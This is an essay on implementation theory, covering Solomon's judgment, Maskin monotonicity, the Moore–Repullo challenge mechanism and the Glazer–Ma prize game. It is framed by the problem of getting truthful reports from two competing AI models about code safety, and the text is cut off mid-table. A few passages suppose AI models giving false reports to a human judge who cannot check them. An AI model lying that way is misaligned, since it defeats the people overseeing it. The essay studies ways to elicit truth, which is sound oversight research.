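# Solomonic mechanisms for getting truthful reports from competing AI models

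## Solomon's problem and the terms needed to analyse it

Implementation theory is a branch of economics about how to reach a good decision when other people know more than the person deciding. The decider sets rules for who may say what and what follows from each answer. The theorist looks for rules that lead those people, each acting in their own interest, to bring about the outcome the decider wants. Maskin described the wider field in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), as the "engineering" side of economic theory because it starts from a goal and works back to an institution that would achieve it.

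A Solomonic mechanism is a set of rules for a judge who must decide between two parties when both know a fact that the judge cannot check and each claims whatever suits it. The name comes from the biblical King Solomon, who judged between two women. The economist Richard Holden wrote in The Conversation that this judgment is, as far as he knows, the first reported instance of implementation theory. Formal study began with Maskin in 1977. Since the late 1980s, economists have designed a series of mechanisms under which lying leaves the liar worse off, even though the judge has no other way to learn the truth.

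The same predicament can arise with AI models. One model might report that a program it has written is safe to run, while another reports that the program has a serious flaw. The person who has to decide may be unable to read the code, and both models understand it better. Asking a third model would only add another claim. Rules that penalised a model for a false report would let the person act on the answer without checking the code. Whether a model can lose anything that matters to it, as the women before Solomon could, is a separate and harder question.

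### The judgment and the problem behind it

The story fills thirteen verses of *1 Kings, Chapter 3*, as published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops. Two women who share a house come before the king. Each has recently borne a son, and one of the babies has died in the night. The first woman accuses the other of swapping the dead child for the living one while she slept. The other denies it. Nobody else was in the house, so Solomon has no witness to call. He sends for a sword and orders his men to cut the living child in two and give each woman half. One of them begs him to give the baby to her rival rather than kill it. The other answers, "It shall be neither mine nor yours. Cut it in two!" Solomon gives the child to the woman who begged and declares her the mother.

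In its general form, Solomon's problem is the one that opens *Magical Implementation* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2024). Two parties claim a prize, only one of them deserves it, and nobody else knows the facts that settle which one. *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (Gans and Holden, 2022) lists three features that such disputes share: the rightful claimant is among the claimants, each claimant knows whether its own claim is good, and the rightful claimant and the impostor feel differently about the prize going to somebody else. The paper's modern example is a payment on a blockchain, where an automated program copies another party's claim and submits it as its own.

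*The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003), a survey of the field, calls the two women Ann and Beth. They are the claimants, and Solomon is the judge. The *state* is the disputed fact, which here is either that Ann is the mother or that Beth is. The *social choice rule* specifies the outcome the judge wants in each state. Solomon wants the true mother to have the child. The women rank the possible outcomes as follows, best first:

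| | If Ann is the mother | If Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's ranking | Ann gets the child; Beth gets the child; the child dies | Ann gets the child; the child dies; Beth gets the child |
| Beth's ranking | Beth gets the child; the child dies; Ann gets the child | Beth gets the child; Ann gets the child; the child dies |

Each woman's first choice is always to have the child herself. Her second choice depends on the state. The mother would rather lose the child than see it die, while the impostor would rather see it die than see the mother keep it. Solomon knows both women's preferences in each state, but not which state he is in.

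### Why the king's method is not a reliable rule

A *mechanism* is the set of rules that determines who may say what, in what order, and what outcome and payments follow. The claimants know these rules before they speak. Solomon announces no rule in the biblical text, so economists who analyse his method have to supply one. Serrano does this, as does Artemov (2006) in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*. In Serrano's version, the king asks each woman to name the mother. If they agree, the woman they name gets the child. If they disagree, the child dies.

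To predict what the women will do, economists look for a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of strategies, one for each claimant, in which no claimant can gain by changing only its own. Suppose Ann is the mother. If both women truthfully name Ann, Beth does better by naming herself, because the reports then clash and the child dies, which she prefers to Ann keeping it. If each names herself, Ann does better by naming Beth. If each names the other, Ann does better by naming herself. If both name Beth, neither can do better, because Ann would cause the child's death by contradicting Beth, and Beth already has what she wants. This is the announced rule's only equilibrium, and in it the impostor gets the child. By the same reasoning, Ann gets the child if Beth is the mother.

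In rough outline, the true mother gave up her claim, so both women's reports now pointed to her rival. Solomon then did the opposite of what his rule prescribed, which Serrano calls cheating.

If Solomon had announced the rule he really used, that the child goes to whichever woman offers to give it up, both women would have offered. If Ann gives way, Beth loses the child by insisting but forces a tie by giving way too. If Ann insists, Beth wins the child by giving way. Giving way is therefore better for Beth whatever Ann does, and the same is true for Ann. If Solomon settles ties by tossing a coin, he is right half the time, as he would have been without the sword. Killing the child when there is a tie would be worse, because the true mother would have to insist to prevent the tie, and the rule would then award the child to the impostor.

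The king's method worked because the second woman did not anticipate the test. Artemov attributes its success to the shortsightedness of the women, and Serrano remarks that Beth, the second woman, would probably have started to cry as well had she known. The method can perhaps work once, but the biblical passage ends with all Israel hearing of the judgment, so the next impostor would have known what to say.

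### One good equilibrium is not enough

A harsher penalty partly fixes the announced rule by making truth-telling an equilibrium. Serrano's version of the problem includes another outcome, in which everyone dies, and both women rank it last in both states. The harsher rule imposes this outcome whenever the reports disagree. If Ann is the mother and both women name her, Beth no longer wants to deviate, because Beth herself would die if she contradicted Ann.

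Unfortunately, the lie is also an equilibrium. If both women name Beth, Ann cannot gain by contradicting her, for the same reason. Economists call this *partial implementation*, meaning that at least one equilibrium of the mechanism gives the wanted outcome, but bad equilibria may exist beside it. *Full implementation* means that every equilibrium gives the wanted outcome, in every state. Under the harsh rule, each woman names whoever she expects the other to name, so the child goes to the woman with the reputation for being more stubborn, whether or not she is the mother. The literature on Solomon's problem mostly aims at full implementation, and Maskin's definition requires the equilibrium outcomes to coincide with the ones the judge wants.

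### Threats, and games with an order of moves

Under the harsh rule, the women speak at the same time. In a variant, Ann speaks first and Beth answers after hearing her, and everyone dies if they disagree. Suppose Beth is the mother and plans to name herself whatever Ann says. If Ann believes this, her best reply is to name Beth too, and the child goes to its mother. Neither woman can gain by changing only her own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

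Beth's threat to disagree if Ann names herself is empty, however. Disagreeing would kill everyone, including Beth, so she would let Ann have the child. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* rules out plans like Beth's because it requires each claimant's strategy to be a best reply at every point of the game, including points the players never reach. The usual way to find one is *backward induction*, which means solving the game from its last move to its first. Beth moves last and will agree with whatever Ann has said. Ann knows this, so she names herself and gets the child whether or not she is the mother.

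Having the women move in turn removes the ambiguity about which equilibrium they will play. The rule is still useless to Solomon, because Beth's last choice is the same in both states and he can't use it to tell the states apart.

### How lying can cost something when nobody can check

The judge needs a choice that a claimant would make differently in each state. In the table of rankings, for example, Ann prefers "Beth gets the child" to "the child dies" only if she is the mother. Economists call such a pair a *preference reversal*, and Solomon used this one when he threatened to divide the child. His mistake was to then give the child to the woman who had chosen to give it up. Once claimants know that this will happen, they are no longer choosing between those two outcomes, so the judge can't infer the state from their answers. A sound mechanism has to deliver the outcome the claimant picks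 and still reach the right decision.

Maskin's lecture illustrates this surprising possibility with a small example. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Both care mostly about the present in state 1 and mostly about the future in state 2. They know which state holds, but the authority does not. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
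|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both Alice and Bob find tolerable, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it asks them which state it is and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1. The authority learns nothing from their reports, and the coin picks the right fuel half the time.

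Maskin's better mechanism never mentions the state. Alice picks a row while Bob picks a column, and the cell gives the fuel.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whichever row Alice picks, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice expects Left and prefers oil to nuclear, so she picks Top, and the outcome is oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whichever column Bob picks. Bob expects Bottom and prefers gas to nuclear, so he picks Right, and the outcome is gas. Each state has a single Nash equilibrium, which gives the fuel the authority wanted.

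The cells show that lying would leave either player worse off. In state 1 Alice prefers gas to oil, and she could try to get it by playing Bottom, as she would in state 2. But Bob is playing Left, so she would end up with nuclear power, her last choice. If Bob tried to get oil in state 2, he would also end up with nuclear power, his last choice in that state. The rules discourage both lies without anyone having to inspect the facts or catch a liar. They attach different consequences to the same move, and how much a claimant minds those consequences depends on the fact in dispute.

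### What everyone has to know

Alice's choice in state 1 depends on what she predicts Bob will choose, so she has to know how he ranks the fuels. In state 2, Bob has to be able to work out the same about her. The usual assumption is *complete information*, meaning that the state is common knowledge among the claimants but the judge does not know it. *Common knowledge* means that each claimant knows the state, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on. Serrano thinks the assumption is most useful where there are few parties, such as a home owner and a contractor who both saw how many days the plumber failed to turn up. It also seems natural for two women alone in a house, but it could fail there. The woman who tells the story says that she recognised the swap only when she looked at the dead child in the morning light, and a mother could make an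 honest mistake about that.

The judge must also know how the claimants' preferences vary with the state, and the biblical text is ambiguous about this. Gans and Holden interpret the second woman's reply as indifference to what happens to a child she cannot have. Guha (2014), in *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem*, interprets it as malice, saying that the woman places no value on the child and gains only from depriving her rival. Most economists have followed Glazer and Ma, who in 1989 recast the baby as a prize that the true mother values more highly. Artemov objects that the story does not support this, because the impostor may be just as eager to have the child.

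Guha's reading fits the text best. The second woman called for the sword after her rival had offered to let her have the living baby, so she was turning the child down. That is hard to reconcile with the table of rankings above, in which getting the child is her first choice. The disagreement matters in practice because a mechanism designed for one set of preferences can fail under another. Gans and Holden concede that malice would defeat their own mechanism unless its fines were large enough.

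Artemov points out that, with the rankings in the table, no mechanism in which both women report at once can implement Solomon's goal exactly, whatever penalty it uses. This is because the goal violates a condition that economists now call Maskin monotonicity.

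## Why asking both claimants at once fails: Maskin's condition, 1977

Maskin monotonicity is a test that the judge can apply to their goal before designing any mechanism. If a monotonic social choice rule chooses an outcome in one state, it must also choose that outcome in any second state where no claimant prefers something to it that they did not prefer to it in the first.

Maskin (1999) proved in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, which had circulated since 1977, that a judge can fully implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is monotonic. With three or more claimants, monotonicity is also enough if the rule satisfies a usually mild condition called no veto power.

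Many reasonable goals fail this test. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) gives the example of households deciding whether to build a bridge. If the bridge is worth building, it is still worth building when one household comes to value it more. But suppose the rule also charges households more if they value the bridge more. When one household's valuation rises from 1 to 100, the old decision (build, and charge everyone as before) has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic rule cannot raise that household's charge. Some familiar voting rules also fail the test, such as giving the office to whoever has the most first-place votes.

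### The proof

*Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) proves in three lines that monotonicity is necessary. Here f(θ) is the outcome the judge wants in state θ, and Lᵢ(a, θ) is the set of outcomes that claimant i ranks no higher than a in that state. The rule f is monotonic if f(θ′) = a whenever f(θ) = a and Lᵢ(a, θ) is contained in Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every claimant i.

Suppose some mechanism fully implements f. In state θ it must have a Nash equilibrium whose outcome is a. Claimant i cannot gain by changing only its own message, so every outcome it could bring about that way lies in Lᵢ(a, θ). Now suppose the state is θ′ and a has fallen in nobody's ranking. The same outcomes then lie in Lᵢ(a, θ′), so there is still no claimant who can gain by changing only its own message. The old messages are therefore an equilibrium in θ′, with outcome a. Full implementation allows no unwanted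 equilibrium outcomes, so a must be what the judge wants in θ′.

The argument holds for any number of claimants, any number of messages and penalties of any severity, so asking better questions won't avoid the problem.

### Why Solomon's goal fails the test

The outcomes are a (Ann gets the child), b (Beth gets the child) and c (the child dies). As tabulated earlier, if Ann is the mother, she ranks them a, b, c and Beth ranks them b, c, a. If Beth is the mother, Ann ranks them a, c, b and Beth ranks them b, a, c.

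Solomon wants outcome a in the first state and b in the second. In the second state, Ann still ranks a first, and Beth ranks it second instead of last. Because a has not fallen in either woman's ranking, a monotonic rule that gives Ann the child in the first state must also do so in the second. Solomon's goal is therefore not monotonic, and no mechanism can fully implement it in Nash equilibrium. *Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms* (Pauly, 2018) uses the same three outcomes and rankings and reaches the same conclusion.

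The proof also shows how the lie would succeed. Suppose that Ann is the mother and that some mechanism has an equilibrium in which she gets the child. Beth would rather get the child herself or have it cut in half, so the rules must not let her bring about either outcome by changing her own message. Now suppose that Beth is the mother and the women send those same messages. Ann has her first choice, so she has no reason to change her message. Beth wants the child, but changing her message can't get her anything better and may lead to something worse, such as the outcome in which everyone dies. The same messages are therefore still an equilibrium, and Ann gets the child even though she is the impostor.

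*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes the condition in terms of a whistle-blower. If the claimants report a false state, at least one of them must be able to gain by objecting. The reward for objecting must be something that claimant would not want if the report were true, since otherwise they would object to true reports too.

Maskin's energy example passes this test. If the true state is 2 but the consumers play as they would in state 1, the outcome is oil, and Alice can object by switching to Bottom, which gives her nuclear power. She prefers nuclear power to oil in state 2 but not in state 1. If the true state is 1 but they play as they would in state 2, Bob can object by switching to Left, which also gives him nuclear power.

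Solomon has no such reward to offer. If Beth is the mother but both women act as though Ann is, only Beth could be the whistle-blower. The only outcome she prefers to Ann getting the child is getting the child herself, but she would also prefer that if she were the impostor.

Money could supply what is missing. If the mother would pay more for the child than the impostor would, Solomon could offer Beth the child at a price between the two amounts, and she would accept only if she were the mother. This is one reason it matters so much whether economists may treat the baby as a prize with a price. Solomon cannot make this offer under the rankings above because they do not include money.

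### What a third claimant would add

The second half of Maskin's theorem is more encouraging. It relies on a condition called no veto power, which means that if all the claimants except perhaps one rank an outcome first, the judge must want that outcome. Maskin points out that this condition imposes no restriction when three or more people are dividing goods, because each wants the biggest share and so no two have the same favourite outcome.

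Maskin stated this half in 1977 without a complete proof, and other economists supplied rigorous ones between 1986 and 1988. The proofs work by building a mechanism. In the version that Serrano presents, each claimant names a state, an outcome and a whole number, and the judge applies three rules:

1. If everyone names the same state, the outcome wanted in that state and the number zero, the judge carries out that outcome.
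2. If all but one do so, the judge looks at what the dissenter has asked for. The dissenter gets it only if, in the state that the others named, the dissenter would have liked it no better than the agreed outcome. Otherwise the agreed outcome stands.
3. In every other case, whoever has named the highest number chooses the outcome.

When everyone tells the truth, a dissenter can get only outcomes they like no better, so truth-telling is an equilibrium. Suppose instead that everyone names the same false state and the agreed outcome is wrong. Because the rule is monotonic, there must be another outcome that some claimant prefers in the true state but would not have preferred in the named one. The second rule lets that claimant ask for it and get it, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

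The third rule covers the remaining cases. Once reports differ, every claimant, except possibly one, can get their favourite outcome by naming a high enough number. These claimants will keep naming higher numbers unless they all already have their favourite outcome. If they do, the no-veto-power condition guarantees that the judge wants that outcome too.

Critics have called the contest over numbers unnatural. Serrano replies that it is only a method of proof, and that a designer with a particular problem can usually find something more realistic. Later work has replaced it with finite mechanisms where the judge can use lotteries and fines.

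Adding a witness would not by itself solve Solomon's problem. Suppose that a neighbour also knew who the mother was but did not care who got the child, and that the king followed the majority. Everyone telling the truth would be an equilibrium, but so would everyone telling the same lie, because in either case no one could change the result by changing only her own report. And since the neighbour's ranking is the same in both states, outcome a would still not have fallen in anyone's ranking. The neighbour would help only if her own preferences depended on who the mother was.

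### Why two claimants are harder than three

Maskin's mechanism relies on identifying the dissenter. With three claimants, the judge can do this when two reports match. If there are only two claimants and they disagree, the judge knows that at least one report is false but has no majority to show which, so the judge must respond the same way whichever claimant gave it.

In Solomon's case the mechanism needs one message from each woman that leads to a when Ann is the mother, and another from each that leads to b when Beth is:

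| | Beth names Ann | Beth names herself |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann names herself** | Ann gets the child | ? |
| **Ann names Beth** | ? | Beth gets the child |

The top right cell, where each woman names herself, is the difficult one. Either Beth is the mother and Ann has lied, or Ann is the mother and Beth has lied, and the same outcome has to deter both lies.

To deter Ann from lying when Beth is the mother, the outcome when both women claim the child must be no better for Ann than b, which she ranks lowest. That rules out a and c. To deter Beth when Ann is the mother, the same outcome must be no better for Beth than a, which rules out b and c. No outcome meets both conditions, so with only these three, Solomon can't even make truth-telling an equilibrium.

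The harsher penalty, under which everyone dies, does deter both lies. Maskin and Sjostrom note that a suitable punishment is usually available when the claimants care about money or goods, since the judge can take enough from both. But a judge who punishes every disagreement will also punish a claimant who has told the truth, and the agreed lie remains an equilibrium.

Asking two claimants at once sometimes works. In the energy example, coal and nuclear power fill the two cells that correspond to disagreement, and each deters whichever player might have caused it. That works because the authority knows that only two pairs of rankings are possible. Suppose instead that the judge cannot rule out any ranking and refuses to choose an outcome when both claimants prefer some other one. Maskin, and separately Hurwicz and Schmeidler in 1978, showed that the only rules the judge can then fully implement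 with two claimants are dictatorial, meaning that the same claimant always gets its favourite outcome, whatever the other wants.

The no-veto-power condition also fails here. With two claimants, "all except perhaps one" can mean just one, so Solomon would have to want both a and b in every state. Moore and Repullo call the condition "hopelessly strong" in the two-person case. Economists had no general sufficient conditions for two claimants until Moore and Repullo, in *Nash Implementation*, and Dutta and Sen (1991), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Two-Person Nash Implementation*, worked out the exact conditions.

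### When the state changes nobody's preferences

Everything so far concerns Nash equilibrium, but one limit on what a judge can achieve holds no matter how the judge predicts the claimants' behaviour.

Suppose Ann and Beth both claim a cash prize, and either Ann or Beth is the rightful winner. Each wants the money for herself and values it the same whether or not she is the rightful winner, so she ranks every combination of prize and fine the same way in both states. The messages they can send and their beliefs about anything that affects what they will receive are also the same in both states. The rules must be the same too, because the judge doesn't know the state and can't make the rules depend on it. These elements make up the game, so both states produce the same game.

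An equilibrium concept assigns a set of predicted outcomes to each game, so the same game always gets the same predictions. If the claimants rank the outcomes the same way in two states, they play the same game in both. If the judge wants Ann to win in one state and Beth in the other, at least one state must then have a wrong equilibrium outcome or no equilibrium. Taking turns, adding rounds or using lotteries makes no difference. Serrano proves a general version of this result for any equilibrium concept that depends only on how the claimants rank the outcomes. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, also observe that when preferences do not depend on the state, full implementation fails under virtually any equilibrium concept, unless the judge wants the same outcome in every state.

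A claimant's stronger feelings help a judge only if they reverse the ranking of some pair of outcomes, as they would if the rightful owner were willing to pay a price that the impostor would refuse. It doesn't help that one claimant deserves the prize more. Two AI models that each wanted only to have their own report accepted would be in the same position as two people who each wanted only the cash.

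The impossibility result concerns full implementation, so it does not exclude the possibility that people who both know the truth will settle on it when the rules allow several equilibria. Moore and Repullo doubt that they will, because the claimants may all prefer one of the lies. In their example, a manager wants a team to work hard, but the employees have a false and mutually consistent set of reports that lets them shirk. It is reasonable to expect them to choose it. I don't think Solomon can count on his claimants to settle on the truth either, because they want opposite things and the impostor has no reason to tell it.

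The argument also implies that a judge needs something that differs between the states. This could be evidence that only an honest claimant can produce, a chance that somebody will later check the facts, or a slight dislike of lying, which Kartik and colleagues use in their mechanism.

This stronger impossibility does not apply to Solomon's original problem, because the women's rankings of the outcomes depend on which of them is the mother. Each woman would rather lose the child than see it die only if she is its mother. But the judge can't use this difference in Nash equilibrium, because it does not lower the right outcome in either woman's ranking. One way to use such differences is to accept a probability just below one of getting the right outcome. Kartik and colleagues object that the outcome in the remaining cases may be very unfair or wasteful, and that the method achieves much less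 with only two claimants. Moore and Repullo instead had the claimants move in turn, which lets the judge use a claimant's choice between two outcomes that he never expects to carry out.

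## Report, challenge and test: the Moore–Repullo mechanism, 1988

Maskin's proof takes the claimants' equilibrium messages from one state and shows that they are still an equilibrium in another. When claimants move in turn, a strategy also includes plans for stages that the game may never reach. A claimant may be willing to carry out such a plan in one state but not in another. Moore and Repullo built their mechanism on this difference.

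### How taking turns escapes Maskin's condition

Moore and Repullo's opening example has two traders dividing a stock of goods. Both traders know whether the state is C or L, two patterns of taste, but the judge does not. The judge wants the allocation f(C) in state C and f(L) in state L. Trader 1 prefers f(C) in both states, so he will report C even in state L unless something deters him. When the state changes from C to L, f(C) falls in neither trader's ranking, so the judge's goal is not monotonic.

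The judge can succeed with three stages:

1. Trader 1 reports the state. If he reports L, the judge carries out f(L) and the game ends.
2. If he reports C, trader 2 can agree, and the judge carries out f(C). Otherwise trader 2 challenges the report.
3. After a challenge, trader 1 chooses between two other allocations, x and y, and the judge carries out his choice.

Moore and Repullo call x and y a test pair. Trader 1 prefers x in state C and y in state L, so his choice between them reveals the state. The judge also needs trader 2 to prefer y to f(C) in state L, and f(C) to x in state C. Trader 1 must also prefer f(L) to y in state L.

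If the state is L, trader 1 would choose y at the last stage, so trader 2 gains by challenging a false report of C. Trader 1 foresees this and reports L. If the state is C, trader 1 would choose x, so trader 2 would lose by challenging, and trader 1 can safely report C.

The lie is still a Nash equilibrium in state L if trader 2 believes that trader 1 would answer a challenge by choosing x. But that threat is empty, as Beth's was, so subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium. Maskin's condition requires a preference reversal that involves the disputed outcome, whereas the reversal here is between x and y, neither of which the judge carries out in equilibrium.

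Having the women speak in turn does not solve Solomon's problem while he has only three outcomes to choose from. A subgame perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so the earlier finding that no outcome deters both women's lies holds whatever order they speak in. The impostor ranks the right outcome last, so she loses nothing by trying for a better one. Solomon needs something else he can take from her, such as money.

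### A sale with a fine, an offer and a coin toss

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) works through the standard example with money, which comes from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller has one item, which cost her nothing to make. It is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both the buyer and the seller can see the quality, but a court cannot. They want a contract under which the item is always sold and the buyer pays exactly what it is worth to him.

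This goal fails Maskin's test for the same reason as charging households more for a bridge that they value more. The contract therefore has stages:

1. The buyer announces the quality. If he announces "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller can let the announcement stand, in which case he pays 10 and the game ends. Otherwise she challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the item for 6. If he accepts, the seller gets his 6 and the third party passes the fine on to her. If he refuses, she also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

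The game can end in four ways. The table counts the coin toss at its average value and the seller's payoff in money only.

| Ending | Buyer, if quality is high | Buyer, if quality is low | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces "high" | 0 | −4 | 14 |
| Buyer announces "low", no challenge | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Challenge, buyer accepts the offer | −1 | −5 | 15 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses the offer | −2 | −4 | −9 |

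Suppose first that quality is high, and that the buyer has lied and been challenged. At the last move, he has already lost the fine, whatever he does. Accepting the offer gains him 14 − 6 = 8, while a 50% chance of getting the item is worth 7, so he accepts. The seller can foresee this. She gets 9 + 6 = 15 by challenging and 10 by letting the announcement stand, so she challenges. The buyer can therefore expect 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 if he lies and 14 − 14 = 0 if he tells the truth, so he announces "high".

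Now suppose the quality is low. If the seller challenged, the buyer would gain 10 − 6 = 4 by accepting the offer, but the coin toss is worth 5 to him, so he would refuse. The seller would then lose 9 instead of receiving 10, so she lets the announcement stand. (Aghion and colleagues put her result at −4, because they count her half-chance of keeping the item as worth 5, but she still loses by challenging.) The buyer gets 0 by announcing "low" and 10 − 14 = −4 by announcing "high", so he tells the truth again.

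Each state has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, and in it nobody pays a fine and nobody tosses a coin.

The buyer accepts any price below half of what the item is worth to him, which is 7 if the quality is high and 5 if it is low, so any price between 5 and 7 would separate the two cases. At a price of 6, a liar who has been challenged gains 8 before the fine, so the fine has to be more than 8. It could be much larger, since nobody expects to pay it. The contract could also do without the coin toss by offering the item at 12 and leaving it with the seller if the buyer refuses.

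### What each move takes for granted

The mechanism requires the buyer to care only about his own gain at the last move, even though he has just paid a fine because of the seller. If the quality is high, refusing the offer costs him only 1 but costs the seller 24, so a buyer who resented the challenge might refuse out of spite. Whoever writes the contract must also know what the item could be worth to the buyer and how he feels about risk. A buyer who disliked risk enough would accept the offer even for a low-quality item, and the test would then wrongly show that he had lied.

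The seller has to know the quality and trust the buyer to know it too and to choose accordingly. If she challenges, she gains 5 compared with keeping quiet if he accepts the offer, and loses 19 if he refuses. Challenging is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks he is more than 19/24 (about 79%) likely to accept.

The buyer has to predict all of this at the first move. If the quality is high, a lie gains him 4 when the seller lets it pass and costs him 1 when she challenges, so he does better by telling the truth only if he thinks the chance of a challenge is above 80%. If the quality is low, he has to trust her not to challenge a true report, and only her self-interest stops her. A challenge would make him pay the fine even though he had been honest, and he would end at −4.

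The buyer's report depends on what he thinks the seller expects him to do at the end. The argument therefore assumes that the quality is common knowledge. For the same reason, even very small doubts about it can undo the result, as Aghion and colleagues proved.

The contract also works only if the buyer can pay 15 in cash after a challenge, which is more than the item is ever worth to him. The buyer and seller must not make a private deal at the third party's expense. Someone must also enforce the rules to the end, even if the coin toss leaves the item with a seller who has no use for it.

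### The general mechanism

Moore and Repullo's own version with money handles any decision d that affects two claimants. Claimant 1's payoff is u₁(d, θ₁) − t₁, where θ₁ describes her preferences and t₁ is what she pays. Claimant 2 knows θ₁ and the judge does not. Claimant 1 reports her preferences as θ₁, truthfully or not, and claimant 2 either agrees or challenges by naming some other preferences, φ₁. After a challenge, claimant 1 pays a fine Δ and chooses between decision x at price tₓ and decision y at price tᵧ. The judge picks these options so that

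- u₁(x, θ₁) − tₓ > u₁(y, θ₁) − tᵧ
- u₁(x, φ₁) − tₓ < u₁(y, φ₁) − tᵧ

Someone with the reported preferences would choose x, while someone with the preferences the challenger named would choose y. In the sale, x is the coin toss and y is the offer at 6. If claimant 1 chooses y, the challenge was justified and the challenger receives the fine. If she chooses x, the challenger also pays Δ. She pays her fine either way, so its size cannot affect her choice, and the judge can make it as large as necessary.

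The claimants then swap roles so that the judge can learn claimant 2's preferences. If nobody has challenged, the judge carries out what the social choice rule specifies for the two reports. That rule can be anything, provided the gain from lying is limited, so that a large enough fine outweighs it. The judge still has to know the function u₁ to pick x and y.

With more than two claimants, each claimant's preferences need to be known to only one other claimant, who can then act as the challenger. Moore and Repullo call this "a strong and surprising result".

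### What Moore and Repullo proved

Moore and Repullo also prove results for payoffs that do not take this simple form. They assume what they call an economic environment, whose main feature is a divisible private good, such as money, that everyone wants more of and that the judge can redistribute. They also require a preference reversal between any two states. Under these assumptions and complete information, a judge with three or more claimants can fully implement any social choice function, monotonic or not, in subgame perfect equilibrium.

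With two claimants, the mechanism also needs a bad outcome that both like less than anything else the judge might carry out while seeking the truth. Destroying the private good, so that neither gets any, would usually be bad enough. The judge imposes this outcome when the first reports clash, as in the harsh rule for Solomon. Unlike that rule, the mechanism lets a claimant break an agreed lie by calling for the later stages, where a test pair exposes it.

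The mechanism never needs more than three stages in an economic environment. This bound follows from a condition that Moore and Repullo showed to be necessary. The condition allows the preference reversal to come at the end of a chain of outcomes, where each step gives some claimant a reason not to move along the chain if the original report was true. Longer chains need more stages, but a private good keeps the chain short. Claimants may move at the same time within each of the three stages. In the version with money, they move one at a time, and the mechanism takes three moves for each claimant whose preferences the judge wants to learn.

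The general mechanisms are much less natural than the sale. Claimants name states, outcomes and whole numbers, as in the proof of Maskin's theorem, and later raise "flags". Moore and Repullo say they present these mechanisms to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

The mechanism can also run into difficulty when the judge would accept more than one outcome in the same state. Ogaku (2025) points out in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* that claimants in the general mechanism can still fail to coordinate on which outcome to announce. Moore and Repullo concede that two claimants might each choose at random between two acceptable outcomes, and a mismatch would trigger the bad outcome.

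Moore and Repullo's conditions for two claimants are sufficient but not necessary. In *Compromise by "multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) fully implement a compromise that does not satisfy those conditions. Their mechanism uses no money and has the two parties propose sets of options to each other. They add that nobody has yet found the exact conditions for two claimants.

The requirement that preferences differ between states can be met even when everyone always wants more money. In one of Moore and Repullo's applications, two partners in a project agree that whoever does better will compensate the other, but only they can see the returns. As with two people claiming the same cash prize, their preferences over sums of money are the same in every state. But if people become more willing to gamble as they get richer, a partner's choice between two lotteries can reveal how much he has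 earned, so the judge can use the lotteries as a test pair. This test would not work if a partner's attitude to risk did not change with wealth.

### The use economists made of it

The result challenged economists' explanation of ownership and authority, which held that contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee or describe everything that might happen. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued that this need not matter if the parties can foresee their possible payoffs. The parties can write a contract about payoffs, fill in the physical details later, and rely on challenges and penalties to keep each other truthful. The proof uses Moore and Repullo's conditions and requires the parties to commit not to renegotiate, although Maskin and Tirole show that the usual models don't need this commitment if the parties are at least slightly risk-averse.

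Hart and Moore (1998) answered in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Nine years later, they raised a simpler objection in *Incomplete Contracts and Ownership*, even though Moore had helped to invent the mechanism. If the model behind these mechanisms were accurate, some firms would use them. None seem to, so Hart and Moore concluded that the model might be missing something important.

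## Making claimants pay to contest: Glazer and Ma and their successors, 1989–2012

A year after Moore and Repullo published their general mechanisms, Glazer and Ma's *Efficient Allocation of a "Prize"* (1989) gave a simple solution to Solomon's own case. It treats the child as a prize that each woman values at some amount of money. The rightful owner values the prize more than the impostor does, and each woman knows both values. The judge can collect money from either woman, but he wants the owner to get the prize without paying anything.

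The problem would be easy if it were acceptable for the true owner to pay. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can do no better than to bid what the prize is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If the prize is worth 100 to the owner and 20 to the impostor, the owner wins, but she pays 20 for something that was already hers. The economist Andolfatto suggests on his blog that Solomon could instead assign the child at random and rely on the Coase theorem. The theorem holds that people who can bargain without cost will reach the efficient outcome, whoever starts as the owner. But if the impostor won the draw, the true owner would have to pay her for the child.

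### A price that only the owner would pay

Pauly sets out the two-person game for women who both claim a painting:

1. The judge asks Ann whether the painting is hers. If she says no, Beth gets it and nobody pays.
2. If Ann says yes, the judge asks Beth. If Beth says no, Ann gets it and nobody pays.
3. If both women claim it, Beth gets the painting but pays a price that lies between the two values, and Ann pays a small fine.

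Suppose that the price is 60 and the fine is 5. The payoffs are:

| Ending | If Ann is the owner | If Beth is the owner |
|---|---|---|
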